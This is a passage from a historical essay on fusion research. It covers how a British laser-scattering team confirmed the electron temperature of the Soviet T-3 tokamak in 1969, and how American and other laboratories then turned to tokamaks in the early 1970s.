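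Each electron shifts the light twice. If it is moving along the beam, away from the laser, it meets the waves less often, and the light it scatters has a longer wavelength. If it is moving towards the spectrometer, it shortens the wavelength. With v₁ for its speed along the beam and v₂ for its speed towards the spectrometer, the total shift from the laser's wavelength λ₀ is

Δλ = λ₀(v₁ − v₂)/c,

where c is the speed of light. (This holds for electrons much slower than light.) In a plasma in equilibrium at temperature T, each of the two speeds follows a bell curve centred on zero, with an average square of kT/m, where m is the electron's mass. The average square of their difference is twice that. The scattered light therefore forms a bell curve too:

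I(λ) ∝ exp[−(λ − λ₀)²/w²], with w = 2λ₀√(kT/mc²).

Here w is the half-width at 1/e, the distance from the centre at which the brightness has fallen to 1/e, or 37 per cent, of its peak. For an angle θ other than 90 degrees, w = 2λ₀ sin(θ/2)√(2kT/mc²).

The quantity mc² is the energy equivalent of an electron's mass, 511,000 eV. For ruby light and a plasma at 100 eV,

w = 2 × 694.3 × √(100/511,000) ≈ 19 nm,

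and at 1,000 eV the same sum gives 61 nm. At the higher temperature a typical electron moves at about 13,000 kilometres a second in any one direction, and the scattered light spreads from the yellow part of the spectrum into the infrared.

A spectrometer spreads the scattered light out by wavelength, and detectors record how much arrives in each band. The experimenters fit a bell curve, read off w and turn the formula round:

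T = 511,000 × (w/2λ₀)² eV.

A 10 per cent error in the width becomes an error of about 21 per cent in the temperature. A simple plot can also check whether the plasma has a single temperature. In *Thomson Scattering Systems for Turbulent Plasma Diagnostics*, Muraoka, Mitarai and colleagues (1975) plotted the logarithm of the brightness against the square of the wavelength shift. For electrons in equilibrium, the points fall on a straight line whose slope gives the temperature. A bend in the line means that some electrons do not belong to the same distribution as the rest.

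The temperature comes from the shape of the spectrum, so the experimenters need to know only the relative sensitivity of their detectors at different wavelengths, not how much of the total light they have caught. The electron density is harder to measure because it comes from the total brightness. To measure it, Muraoka and colleagues first filled one of their machines with nitrogen at a known pressure and used the light scattered by the gas as a standard.

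This assumes that the electrons scatter light independently. Electrons in a plasma cluster slightly around the ions, over a distance called the Debye length. The clusters scatter light as groups if its wavelength is long enough compared with that distance. In T-3 the Debye length was between about 10 and 50 thousandths of a millimetre and the wavelength was less than one thousandth, so the electrons scattered the light independently.

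### The missing signal

An electron's effective size as a target for light is 6.65 × 10⁻²⁵ square centimetres. In a plasma with 2 × 10¹³ electrons per cubic centimetre, a beam that crosses one centimetre loses a fraction

6.65 × 10⁻²⁵ × 2 × 10¹³ × 1 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹

of its light, or one photon in 75 billion. Those photons leave in all directions, and a lens might catch a thousandth of them (a round figure chosen for illustration). A pulse of 3 joules contains about 10¹⁹ photons, so roughly 100,000 would reach the lens. Mirrors and filters absorb some of these, and detectors of the 1960s registered only a few per cent of deep red photons, so perhaps a few thousand would count. The experimenters then had to divide those among several bands of wavelength.

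Two kinds of unwanted light could hide such a small signal. The first was stray laser light reflecting off windows and walls. If only one laser photon in ten billion reached the spectrometer by reflection, stray photons would outnumber signal photons by about ten thousand to one. Muraoka and colleagues had this problem years later in Nagoya. Their stray light was as strong as the light scattered by a plasma of about 10¹⁴ electrons per cubic centimetre, several times the density of T-3's plasma, and they could not use a detector at the laser's wavelength. But stray light keeps the laser's wavelength, so experimenters can ignore that part of the spectrum and measure the wavelengths on either side. A hot plasma makes this easier because it shifts more of the signal to those wavelengths.

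The plasma's own glow was a worse problem, because it covers many wavelengths and cannot be avoided by measuring at wavelengths other than 694.3 nm. It nearly ended the expedition. The team had planned to use long laser pulses of 30 joules, which would produce plenty of scattered photons, and the laser worked well beside T-3 while the ring was empty. When the Soviet operators put plasma in the ring, no scattered signal appeared. Impurities in the plasma were shining much more brightly than anyone had expected, and the detectors collected that light throughout the long pulse.

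The team had brought a Q-switch, a fast shutter that fits inside the laser. It holds the light back while the ruby stores energy, then releases it almost at once. The resulting pulse carried only 3 joules but lasted 20 to 30 billionths of a second. Robinson had to install the switch because the other British scientists had gone home for a short time. He was ill with what doctors thought was a stomach ulcer, but had refused to leave because his departure would have jeopardised the project.

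Shortening the laser pulse cut its energy by nine tenths but made the signal easier to detect against the background glow. Connor and Windsor say that the change shortened the observing time by a factor of 100,000. (That would make the original pulse 2 or 3 milliseconds long, rather than the 30 they give.) The detectors then collected 100,000 times less glow, while the signal fell only tenfold. Random variation in the glow, which can hide the signal, falls as the square root of the glow, here by a factor of about 300. The ratio of signal to noise should therefore have improved about thirtyfold. Connor and Windsor put it at about 10 after the change, so on this estimate it had been near 0.3 before, too low for anyone to see the signal.

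The short pulse created a new problem because its power was 100 million watts or more. At that power, the quartz prism that steered the beam absorbed several photons at once, which does not happen with ordinary red light. Bubbles formed in the prism and blocked the beam. After fixing this, Robinson and his Soviet colleagues saw scattered light. Connor and Windsor place this in early July 1969. Forrest dates the breakthrough to 22 July, citing a Polaroid photograph of the signal and an entry in Robinson's notebook: "Indicates Te=1 K eV". The earlier date may be for the first trace of scattered light and the later one for the first convincing reading. Peacock returned to Moscow, and by 6 August the team had 88 results.

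### What the team found

Robinson presented the results in September at a conference in Dubna, north of Moscow. Peacock and colleagues published them in November as *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), in the centenary issue of *Nature*, which had delayed printing to include them. Sannikov was a co-author, so the paper was jointly British and Soviet.

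The Culham team reported electron temperatures from 100 eV to 1 keV and densities of 1 to 3 × 10¹³ per cubic centimetre, and said that these agreed with the results of other techniques wherever a direct comparison was possible. Some of the spread in temperature is to be expected, because the team took readings at different distances from the centre of the plasma, which is coldest near the wall.

Later accounts give higher figures. Connor and Windsor mention temperatures above 1 keV by August, and 1.5 keV on the last run in December. Chuyanov remembers a result almost twice as good as the one announced at Novosibirsk. That is hard to reconcile with the *Nature* paper, though he may have been thinking of the December run. The published range is safer to use, and its upper end was high enough to answer the doubt about the Soviet figure.

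The laser gave densities 50 per cent higher than the Soviet microwave method. This mattered because the Soviet team had calculated the temperature by dividing the plasma's pressure by its density. If the density was 50 per cent higher, the same pressure would imply a temperature a third lower. But a microwave beam measures the average density along its whole path, while a laser measures the density at one spot. If the density falls away from the centre as a parabola, the density at the centre is exactly one and a half times the average across the tube, so both methods may have been right.

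### Why runaway electrons could not explain it

Gottlieb had suggested that the Soviet instruments were picking up a small number of runaway electrons. The laser was a good test of this because its signal depends on the number of electrons, while the magnetic loop's signal depends on their energy.

If the ordinary electrons in T-3 had a temperature of only 400 eV, and 0.9 per cent of all the electrons were runaways with 100,000 eV each, the average energy would correspond to a temperature of about 1 keV. The runaways would carry about 60 per cent of the total energy, so an instrument that responds to total energy could greatly overestimate the temperature of the ordinary electrons. But each electron scatters roughly the same amount of light, whatever its energy, so the runaways would supply only about 0.9 per cent of the scattered light. The spectrum would still have the 39 nm half-width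 produced by ordinary electrons at 400 eV.

At 1 keV the half-width is 61 nm. The bell curves for the two temperatures differ most clearly away from the centre, as shown below.

| | 400 eV | 1 keV |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width at 1/e | 39 nm | 61 nm |
| Brightness 60 nm from the centre, relative to the peak | 9% | 38% |
| Brightness 100 nm from the centre, relative to the peak | 0.1% | 7% |
| Share of all the light more than 60 nm from the centre | 3% | 17% |

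To turn the first spectrum into the second, fast electrons would have to supply about a seventh of all the scattered light, with the right spread of speeds to fill in a smooth bell curve. A population that large and regular would be a good part of a hot plasma rather than a few runaways in a cold one. Connor and Windsor report that a bell curve fitted the published spectrum.

A later experiment in Osaka shows that Gottlieb's worry was reasonable and that laser light can resolve it. Muraoka and colleagues measured 180 to 250 eV by laser scattering in a plasma where an earlier X-ray measurement had given about 4 keV. They thought the most likely reason was that a few very energetic electrons produced most of the X-rays, while the laser measured the bulk of the electrons. They could not rule out another explanation, since repairs to the machine between the two measurements may have changed the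 plasma. If their preferred explanation is right, the Osaka plasma had the same fault that Gottlieb suspected in T-3.

### What the laser did not measure

Fusion depends on the temperature of the ions, and the T-3 spectrum contained almost no information about it. An ion is thousands of times heavier than an electron, so light hardly moves it and it scatters very little. Laser light can reveal the ions' temperature if the electrons scatter in groups, because the groups move with the ions. Forrest and Peacock later used this effect on a much denser plasma and found ions at 0.7 to 3 keV (*Measurement of the ion temperature in the dense plasma focus*, 1974). In T-3 the electrons scattered independently, so the ion temperature of 300 to 400 eV was still inferred from measurements of escaping atoms and neutrons.

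Each laser pulse lasted 20 to 30 billionths of a second and gave the temperature at one place and one moment, so the laser could not measure the confinement time, which depends on how fast the whole plasma loses heat. Mirnov (2016), in *V. D. Shafranov and Tokamaks*, explains how the Soviet group had worked it out. They measured the current, the voltage that drove it, the change in magnetic field inside the plasma and the distance the plasma had shifted outwards along the ring. They used these measurements to solve three equations, two for the balance of forces on the plasma and one for its energy. This gave them the heat content and the heating power, and they divided the heat content by the heating power to get the confinement time.

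In December 1969, Physics Today's *Cold Octopole and Hot Tokomak Show Long Confinement Times* (1969) reported that the British visitors had confirmed both the high temperature and the long confinement time, but they had measured only the temperature. The confinement time still had to be inferred, though this was a short step, because doubts about the claim of thirty Bohm times had centred on the electron temperature. Once the electrons were shown to be at 1 keV, as the Soviet team had said, the main reason to distrust the claim was gone. The heating power and the exact multiple were still open to doubt, but it was now difficult to argue that T-3 had only ordinary Bohm confinement and that the Soviet team had mismeasured the temperature.

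### The experimenters' regress

Before 1969, physicists could draw opposite conclusions from the same Soviet data because the magnetic loop and the plasma's electrical conductivity gave very different temperatures. Those who thought a tokamak could reach the higher temperature given by the loop had reason to trust it, but not everyone did, and a physicist who considered Bohm's formula close to a law of nature had reason to think the loop was faulty.

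The British sociologist Harry Collins called this kind of circle the experimenters' regress in *Changing Order* (1985). Physicists trust a result if a good instrument produced it, but they judge a new kind of instrument by whether it gives the correct result. If they disagree about what the correct result is, they cannot make either judgement first. Collins's main example was the American physicist Joseph Weber, who announced around 1969 that his large aluminium bars were detecting gravitational waves. Other groups built bars and found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or their bars were not good enough, and physicists could not tell which without already knowing whether there were waves to detect. Collins concluded that evidence and the rules of method could not settle such a dispute by themselves. The scientists had to reach an agreement, based partly on their judgements of each other's competence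 and honesty.

Allan Franklin, an American physicist and philosopher of science, disagreed in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994). He argued that experimenters can calibrate an instrument by giving it a substitute signal whose correct value nobody disputes. If the instrument measures that signal correctly, they have a reason to trust it that does not depend on the disputed result. Weber's critics had done this by sending pulses of known energy into the bars. Collins answered that calibration works only if the substitute is enough like the real signal, and that the parties can disagree about this too. Weber, for example, argued that real gravitational waves might not resemble the pulses.

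The T-3 case fits Franklin's account better because of how the laser works. ZETA served as the laser's substitute signal. The laser and the microwaves had agreed there on 172 eV, in a ring-shaped plasma that nobody in 1969 claimed was remarkable. T-3 was about six times hotter and glowed more, which a follower of Collins might raise as an objection. But the width of the spectrum grows only as the square root of the temperature, so the team had to measure a spectrum about 2.4 times wider than ZETA's, and some T-3 readings were as low as 100 eV, which is colder than ZETA. The formula that connects the two cases comes from the Doppler effect and the ordinary statistics of a hot gas, physics that a sceptic used every day and would have had to reject to keep Collins's circle going. It contains nothing about magnetic confinement, so a physicist could believe firmly in Bohm diffusion and still accept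 it.

The extra glow was a real difference between the two machines, and it stopped the instrument from working. The failure was easy to recognise because the team saw no signal at all with the long pulse, and they did not derive a false temperature from the glow. This was partly luck, as a background that was faint at the centre of the spectrum and strong at the sides could have made a cold plasma look hot.

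Collins's account still explains part of what happened. Connor and Windsor say that word of the confirmation spread rapidly round the world, and few of the people who heard it can have examined a spectrum. Most of them trusted Culham. No other laboratory had brought its own laser to Moscow to check the British one, so a determined doubter could have questioned the British measurement too. But people had reasons to trust the Culham physicists, who had published their method and tested it at home, and whose laboratory had backed a rival machine. After the withdrawn claim about ZETA, Culham was also unlikely to want a second embarrassment. These are social facts, in Collins's sense, but they are also good evidence about how likely the team was to be wrong.

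### What a second instrument adds

How much a second instrument adds depends on whether it is prone to the same errors as the first. A short calculation shows this using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody at the time wrote down anything like them.

Suppose a sceptic in 1968 thinks the electrons must be at either 1 keV or 400 eV, and gives 1 keV a probability of 20 per cent. Suppose also that the magnetic loop would indicate 1 keV nine times in ten if the electrons were at 1 keV, and three times in ten if they were at 400 eV, because of runaway electrons or some other fault. After a 1 keV reading, Bayes' rule multiplies the sceptic's odds of 1 to 4 by 0.9/0.3 = 3. The new odds are 3 to 4, a probability of 43 per cent, so the sceptic would take 1 keV much more seriously but still think 400 eV more likely.

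If a further reading of 1 keV comes from the same loop, and the earlier error was a lasting one, the reading was equally likely whether or not the temperature really was 1 keV, so the sceptic learns nothing. A laser, on its own, would wrongly show 1 keV three times in a hundred. But if whatever caused the loop's error has a one-in-two chance of causing the same error in the laser, the chance of a false reading is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.515. The table gives the outcome for this and other cases, each starting from 43 per cent.

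| Source of the second reading | Chance of the reading if the electrons are at 1 keV | Chance if they are at 400 eV | Sceptic's new probability of 1 keV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same loop, with a lasting error | 0.9 | 0.9 | 43% |
| A laser that shares half the loop's errors | 0.9 | 0.515 | 57% |
| A laser that shares a tenth of them | 0.9 | 0.127 | 84% |
| A laser that shares none | 0.9 | 0.03 | 96% |

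In the last three rows, the laser's own accuracy stays the same and only the overlap between its errors and the loop's changes. That change alone moves the sceptic from roughly even odds to near certainty.

On T-3, the two measurements shared few sources of error. Generator noise or runaway electrons knocked sideways could distort the loop's reading, but neither would widen the spectrum of scattered laser light by the amount needed to match. The laser measurement had other weaknesses, such as plasma glow and errors in the estimated sensitivity of the detectors to each colour, which did not affect the loop.

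The laser belonged to the British, which was an advantage separate from its working on a different principle. If the Kurchatov group had built its own ruby laser, the measurement would still have been independent of the loop, but a sceptic could have wondered whether people who had spent years defending a high temperature were choosing the spectra that supported it. If the British had used a copy of the Soviet loop, honest outsiders would have repeated any error that runaway electrons caused. The Culham team did have an interest in showing that its laser could work on a difficult machine. This gave it a motive to report a clear spectrum, but not a wide one, because a clear spectrum at 400 eV would have been just as much of a success for the laser and would have proved Gottlieb right.

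Artsimovich's offer was itself some evidence for the Soviet figures, even before any measurements were made. He was letting a foreign laboratory bring its own instrument, open up his machine and take home whatever it found. A group that privately doubted its figures would have had much to lose from this and little to gain compared with just repeating them. The offer therefore made deliberate exaggeration unlikely, though the Soviet team could still have been honestly wrong about an instrument.

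The check still relied on Soviet physicists, who ran T-3 and produced each plasma that the British measured. They might have offered their best pulses, which would have made the tokamak's average performance look better than it was but would not have affected the question disputed at Novosibirsk, whether the machine had reached 1 keV at all. The evidence also came from a single tokamak. *Measurement of the electron temperature and density distributions in the plasma* later partly eased that concern by reporting laser measurements on the smaller TM-3, with electron temperatures of 150 to 1,200 eV. But TM-3 was a Soviet machine too, and in the autumn of 1969 no laboratory outside the Soviet Union had yet produced such a plasma in a tokamak.

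## How laboratories switched to tokamaks, 1969 to the mid-1970s

On 1 May 1970, less than a year after the Culham team first saw scattered light in Moscow, Princeton started up a tokamak that soon matched T-3. American interest in tokamaks began before the team's laser result, and most of the money came several years after it, so accounts of a sudden switch are only partly true. *50 Years of Fusion Research* (Meade 2009) gives the usual explanation, that sceptics became advocates "overnight" when Robinson presented the laser results at Dubna, and that the telephone lines to Princeton were busy with instructions for rebuilding its Model C stellarator. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean 2004) calls what followed an "international stampede".

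### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1968 | The Soviet group reports thirty Bohm times at Novosibirsk |
| Spring 1969 | Artsimovich spends a month in the United States and now claims 100 |
| By 1 July 1969 | Five American institutions are proposing tokamaks or similar machines |
| July 1969 | The Culham team sees scattered laser light from T-3 |
| August 1969 | The British telephone their result to a meeting of American fusion researchers |
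| September 1969 | Robinson presents the result at Dubna, and Princeton begins converting Model C |
| November 1969 | Peacock and colleagues publish in *Nature* |
| 1 May 1970 | Princeton's converted machine, the Symmetric Tokamak, starts up |
| 1971 | Oak Ridge completes its tokamak, Ormak |

The third row comes from Physics Today's *US Fusion Experimenters Want to Try Tokomaks Now* (1969), which described a "wave" of proposals after Artsimovich's visit. It named Princeton, Oak Ridge, MIT, the University of Texas and Gulf General Atomic, the company where Ohkawa worked. The issue is dated 1 July, so the magazine's staff must have gathered the news in June at the latest. The Culham team had no signal until early July, and perhaps no convincing one until 22 July, so the laser result cannot have caused these proposals.

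In June the Americans' only evidence was Artsimovich's lectures, which included the new figure of 100 Bohm times and the neutron count that supported his ion temperature. Some of them probably also knew that a British team was in Moscow with a laser. If so, a proposal took little effort and gave them an early chance to build a tokamak if the measurement came out well. Oak Ridge may have started even earlier. According to Wikipedia's *Herman Postma*, the head of Oak Ridge's fusion division decided to build a tokamak after attending the 1968 conference in Russia.

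Cutting up a working machine is much harder than writing a proposal, and Princeton cut up Model C only after the laser result. The title of the engineers' paper on the work gives the time taken as eight months "from Proposal to Plasma". Counting back from 1 May 1970 puts the proposal at about the beginning of September 1969, a few weeks after the telephone call from the British. So Artsimovich's visit seems to have created the interest, and the laser result then removed the main reason for a sceptic like Gottlieb to hold back. Without the laser result, Oak Ridge would probably still have built Ormak, and the Americans would have tested the Soviet claim on their own machine a year or two later. Model C might have survived until then.

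Physics Today reported that two results had excited the physicists at Dubna. One was the tokamak's, and the other came from Ohkawa's latest multipole, a ring-shaped machine with internal conductors, which had also held plasma for a very long time. By November Ohkawa could report that a thin, cold plasma in the multipole leaked only at the rate that collisions explain. Results from two different machines now showed that Bohm diffusion was not a law of nature, though only T-3's plasma was hot.

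### What Artsimovich advised

Artsimovich had suggested that the Americans wait. When Tuck and Lubkin interviewed him, Lubkin asked why only the Kurchatov Institute had tokamaks. He replied that they were its house speciality and that countries ought to divide the work. If he were an official adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), he said, he would tell it "to wait one or two years", until his group was sure it had interpreted its main results correctly. Then it might be advisable for American physicists to do the same thing. In the meantime he wanted "peaceful coexistence" between different lines of research, and he named three that could lead to a reactor: ring-shaped machines, magnetic mirrors, and very dense, very short-lived plasmas.

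At Los Alamos he ranked the American programmes. He put the theta pinch first, followed by Astron, a Livermore machine that used a layer of fast electrons to create part of its confining field. Mirrors shared third place with the spherator, a Princeton ring with a single conductor inside the plasma. His hosts accused him of flattering them and of probably telling each laboratory something different, so he signed and dated the list and posed for a photograph with it, though he later revised it. The American list did not include a tokamak. For the Soviet Union he ranked the tokamak first of five and the stellarator last.

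This advice suited him, since a two-year delay in America would have preserved Moscow's lead. It was also sensible, because in the spring of 1969 nobody had yet checked the electron temperature independently or could explain why confinement improved with current and density. But on the same trip he told the Los Alamos physicists to build machines that pushed as far as possible into the unknown and to let the theorists work on whatever they found. The American laboratories followed this second piece of advice and did not wait, but they kept pursuing several approaches in parallel for about four more years.

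### Why Princeton cut up its stellarator

Princeton already knew how to make a tokamak. According to Stix (1998), in *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton*, Spitzer described the idea in a January 1952 paper and rejected it in the same paragraph, because the current could not run steadily and starting it quickly would probably make the plasma oscillate. In 1956 Stix and a colleague rebuilt a stellarator called B-64 as a flat racetrack, whose coils put no twist in the magnetic field, and drove a strong current through the plasma. Stix calls this "America's first tokamak". Its ions reached more than 100 eV, but Princeton went back to stellarators.

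A much-repeated story explains why Princeton changed course in 1969. AEC officials thought that Model C would be easy to convert to a tokamak, but Harold Furth, a senior physicist at Princeton, refused to consider it. Oak Ridge, which had no other large machine planned, then offered to build a tokamak. Gottlieb took Furth to lunch, and both came back explaining how to convert Model C. Some versions make Furth the laboratory's director, but *Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory Records*, an archive catalogue, shows that Gottlieb held that post from 1961 to 1980. The lunch has no firm date. Princeton was already on the magazine's list of laboratories that wanted a tokamak in June, so if it did resist, it had either given in by then or objected only to losing Model C.

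The story is believable because it fits what is known about the AEC's power over its laboratories. In 1972 GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, examined how the commission managed fusion research. Since 1966 the AEC had required the laboratories to get its approval for any device costing $500,000 or more. In 1967 it rejected Livermore's plan for a levitron, a ring-shaped device with a superconductor floating inside the plasma, because Princeton was about to build something similar. Livermore redesigned the machine, estimated the new cost at $477,000 and built it out of its ordinary budget. It eventually cost about $850,000. Bishop, who then ran the AEC's fusion programme, recorded his misgivings and let the matter drop.

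The AEC had been unable to stop Livermore from building one machine and was unlikely to order Princeton to dismantle another, but it could fund a competitor. AEC officials told the auditors that they used their research priorities to convince laboratories to drop less important work. In its budget letter to Oak Ridge for fiscal year 1972, the commission called Ormak the most important single part of the American programme. Princeton, which had led the work on ring-shaped machines since 1951, could now see its lead passing to Oak Ridge.

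The conversion was also cheap. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lyman Spitzer Jr. \*38 and The Ultimate Energy Source* (1980), it cost $300,000, compared with $36 million for Model C. The GAO audit does not list the Symmetric Tokamak by name, but its $766,000 entry for a stellarator modification is presumably the same project. Even the higher figure is only about 2 per cent of Model C's cost. If the Soviet claims had been wrong, Princeton would have lost little money, though it would have lost its largest stellarator.

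Model C was shaped like a racetrack, with two straight sections joined by two bends. The Princeton team cut out the straight sections and joined the bends to make a circle. The team also machined the supporting structure to fit the new shape, added field coils, installed a wider vacuum chamber, altered the transformers that drove the current and put in a copper liner (Bushnell, Grove and Joyce, 1971, *Princeton's Symmetrical Tokamak from Proposal to Plasma in 8 Months*). When the plasma moves towards the liner, it induces currents in the copper that push it back. Accounts of how long the conversion took range from four to eight months, probably because some count only the building work and others include the design.

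### What the Symmetric Tokamak added

The new machine soon reproduced the T-3 results, then exceeded them. Fusion Energy Base's *ST* gives an electron temperature of 2.2 keV in a magnetic field of 3.5 to 4.5 tesla, about twice the temperature the Culham team had published for T-3.

Princeton's result was better evidence than another laser measurement in Moscow would have been, because it showed that T-3's performance did not depend on something peculiar to T-3. Princeton built its own chamber and ran it with its own staff. It also had no reason to favor the tokamak, since its director had been the best-known critic of the Soviet temperature claim and the laboratory had spent eighteen years on a different kind of machine.

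Princeton had converted its tokamak from the Model C stellarator, so it could also compare the two machines. The laboratory had been getting Bohm confinement on Model C for years with much of the same equipment, so the improvement had to come from something the engineers had changed. Because they had changed the shape, the current, the width of the chamber and the lining all at once, the comparison could not show which change mattered most.

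The AEC told the auditors that experiments on the Symmetric Tokamak had verified that a plasma of near-fusion temperature and density could be confined well enough for a practical reactor, if the much larger plasma in a reactor behaved in the same way. By the end of 1970, physicists had little reason to doubt the T-3 result. They did not know whether a tokamak several times larger would perform as well as they hoped, or how to heat the plasma once the current no longer heated it effectively. Most of the next machines addressed one of these problems.

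### The first wave of tokamaks

Princeton started almost at once on its second tokamak, the Adiabatic Toroidal Compressor (ATC), which it built to heat plasma by compressing it. The AEC's New York office approved a control room for the ATC on 21 May 1970, three weeks after Princeton's first tokamak, the Symmetric Tokamak, began operating. The laboratory spent $86,000 on the project before AEC headquarters approved the machine itself in February 1971.

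Furth and his colleague Shoichi Yoshikawa had worked out the theory. A pulsed vertical field pushes the whole ring of plasma inwards, to a smaller radius R. The field from the coils is stronger there, in proportion to 1/R. A hot plasma carries its magnetic field along with it, so the field multiplied by the plasma's cross-section stays constant, and the cross-section must shrink in proportion to R. The length of the ring also shrinks in proportion to R, so the volume V falls as R². A gas that shrinks too quickly to lose heat warms up according to

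T ∝ V^(−2/3) ∝ R^(−4/3).

ATC reduced the radius from 88 centimetres to 38, a factor of 2.3, so the temperature should have tripled. Physics Today's *Princeton tokamak exceeds supposed density limit* (1973) reported that the ions went from about 200 eV to 600, as predicted, and the electrons from about 1 keV to 2.5, slightly less than predicted. The density reached about twice the previous tokamak record and passed 10¹⁴ per cubic centimetre, which some physicists had thought was a limit. ATC was as stable as T-3 and the Symmetric Tokamak, even though it lacked the copper liner that both of them had and that physicists had believed was vital.

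Oak Ridge had first planned Ormak to match the smaller Soviet tokamak, TM-3. When the Symmetric Tokamak produced its first results in June 1970, that plan looked redundant. The team redesigned Ormak to hold a larger plasma and to heat it by neutral beam injection, one of the methods Artsimovich had mentioned to Lubkin in 1969. The injector accelerates ions, turns them back into neutral atoms so that they can cross the magnetic field, and fires them into the plasma, where they give up their energy in collisions. Oak Ridge had already used such beams in its mirror machines.

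Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *A History of Igniting Innovation* credits Ormak with the first demonstration that neutral beams can heat a tokamak's electrons and the first test of fuelling a tokamak with pellets of frozen hydrogen. Builders also learned from Ormak to avoid gold and tungsten, because atoms of these heavy metals from its gold-plated lining and tungsten parts got into the plasma and made it radiate away a great deal of energy. Princeton fitted low-powered beams to ATC and showed in 1973 that they worked, before Oak Ridge turned on its own beams.

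The other three institutions on the July 1969 list each tried something different. MIT built Alcator, a compact machine with a very strong field. By 1979, according to Murakami and Eubank, it held the record for density multiplied by confinement time, at 3 × 10¹³ seconds per cubic centimetre, thirty times the figure Tuck had given for T-3. At Gulf General Atomic, Ohkawa's group built the Doublet series, whose plasma had a cross-section that was tall and pinched at the waist instead of round. According to Meade, later versions showed that shaping the plasma improves confinement and lets a given field hold a higher pressure. At Texas, William Drummond's group tried to heat a plasma by making it turbulent.

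European and Japanese laboratories also built tokamaks in the early 1970s. France built TFR at Fontenay-aux-Roses, near Paris, and Japan built JFT-2 at Tokai. Culham, which had measured T-3, ran its CLEO machine as a tokamak. The West German laboratory at Garching built the Pulsator tokamak but kept its stellarators. Meade says that Garching and the Japanese universities carried on the main stellarator effort through the 1970s and 1980s, after Princeton left it.

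### Where the American money went

This does not show that the United States had put most of its fusion money into tokamaks. The GAO audit gives spending by laboratory and year but not by type of machine. It does list all 13 devices costing $500,000 or more that the four main laboratories had built since 1966. The following totals group these devices by type.

| Type | Devices | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
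| Rings with a conductor inside the plasma | FM-1, spherator, levitron | $6,265,000 | 32% |
| Magnetic mirrors | Baseball II, 2XII, IMP | $4,912,000 | 25% |
| Tokamaks | Ormak, ATC, the converted Model C | $4,305,000 | 22% |
| Astron | Three modifications | $2,250,000 | 12% |
| Theta pinch | Scyllac | $1,667,000 | 9% |

The most expensive device was FM-1, a Princeton multipole that cost $4.9 million, more than the three tokamaks combined. The table understates the change of direction, because the AEC had approved FM-1 in 1967 and some of the other machines also predate the T-3 results. It includes only spending from the laboratories' operating budgets, so it may leave out some buildings and equipment.

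The budgets of individual laboratories show no rush to tokamaks either. Between fiscal years 1969 and 1972, the largest increase went to Los Alamos, which worked on theta pinches and was at the top of Artsimovich's list. Its operating budget rose by almost half, from $3.2 million to $4.7 million. Oak Ridge's budget rose from $4.6 million to $5.8 million and Princeton's from $7.4 million to $8.0 million. Livermore, the main mirror laboratory, stayed at about $7.5 million. These totals don't show that Princeton was by then spending on tokamaks what it had once spent on stellarators.

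Some programmes closed. Princeton had no large stellarator after 1969. Oak Ridge ended work on its big mirror machine, DCX-2, that year and shut down its last straight mirror, IMP, in 1972. But in 1973 it started up another alternative to the tokamak, the ELMO Bumpy Torus, which ran until 1986. This machine was a ring of mirrors joined end to end so that particles leaking out of one would enter the next. The Livermore mirrors and the Los Alamos theta pinch continued as major programmes.

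In February 1973 Physics Today reported that the AEC's fusion staff had ranked every confinement project and put three near the top: Scyllac, Livermore's mirror machine 2XII, and a planned tokamak, the Princeton Large Torus (PLT). Scyllac had plasma at a few keV and a density of 5 × 10¹⁶ per cubic centimetre, but held it for only 10 microseconds, so its density multiplied by time was 5 × 10¹¹. 2XII reached up to 8 keV, but its product was only about 5 × 10¹⁰. Tokamaks had reached about 10¹² at 2 keV. Each type was therefore still ahead in some respect, much as in Tuck's comparison of 1969. Roy Gould, who ran the AEC programme from 1970 to 1972, credited the new optimism in fusion, in a talk at Caltech, first to T-3 and then to good results from all four American laboratories.

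### PLT, T-10 and the decision to build TFTR

Princeton built PLT to find out whether a larger tokamak would confine plasma better. Its plasma was to be 45 centimetres in radius, three or four times as large as T-3's, and to carry up to 1.6 million amperes. It cost about $13 million. The designers expected it to hold a plasma of 10¹⁴ ions per cubic centimetre at 2 to 3 keV for about 0.3 seconds.

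Simple diffusion, in which confinement time grows as the square of the plasma's radius, gives almost the same figure. If T-3's plasma was about 12 centimetres in radius and kept its energy for 20 milliseconds, as Tuck had it, PLT should manage

0.02 × (45/12)² ≈ 0.28 seconds.

The Kurchatov Institute built T-10, which was about the same size as PLT and kept the copper shell and iron transformer core of T-3. The two new machines began operating at the end of 1975. Murakami and Eubank report that PLT's best confinement time by 1979 was 0.1 seconds. This was a third of what its designers had hoped for, but five times Tuck's figure for T-3. Neutral beams heated PLT's ions to 6.5 keV.

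Before these results came in, AEC officials told Congress in July 1973 that they wanted a machine that would burn deuterium and tritium, the fuel of a real reactor. Oak Ridge was already planning one. Its design study, *ORMAK-F/BX facility*, described a large tokamak that would run on ordinary hydrogen first and on deuterium and tritium later. The machine was supposed to reach a product of density and confinement time of 10¹⁴ seconds per cubic centimetre at 6 keV, a hundred times what any tokamak had achieved.

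Many leading physicists thought this was too big a jump, according to Physics Today's *AEC approves Princeton Tokamak and compares designs* (1974). They included the theorist Marshall Rosenbluth, Bruno Coppi of MIT, Kenneth Fowler of Livermore, and Gottlieb. They objected at a meeting in Washington in December 1973. In January 1974 Robert Hirsch, who now ran the AEC's fusion division, asked for designs based on an easier scheme that Furth and two Princeton colleagues had published in 1971.

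In this scheme, called the two-component method, the machine fires deuterium atoms at 150 keV into a cooler tritium plasma. Many of the fusion reactions happen while the fast deuterium nuclei are slowing down, so most of the plasma does not have to be hot enough to fuse at a useful rate. Calculations suggested that the fusion power could equal the beam power with a density-time product of only 10¹³, a tenth of what the Oak Ridge design needed. Princeton expected about 12 megawatts of fusion power from 10 megawatts of beams, for a few tenths of a second every five minutes. The magnets would need several hundred megawatts more, so the machine would test burning the fuel but come nowhere near producing electricity.

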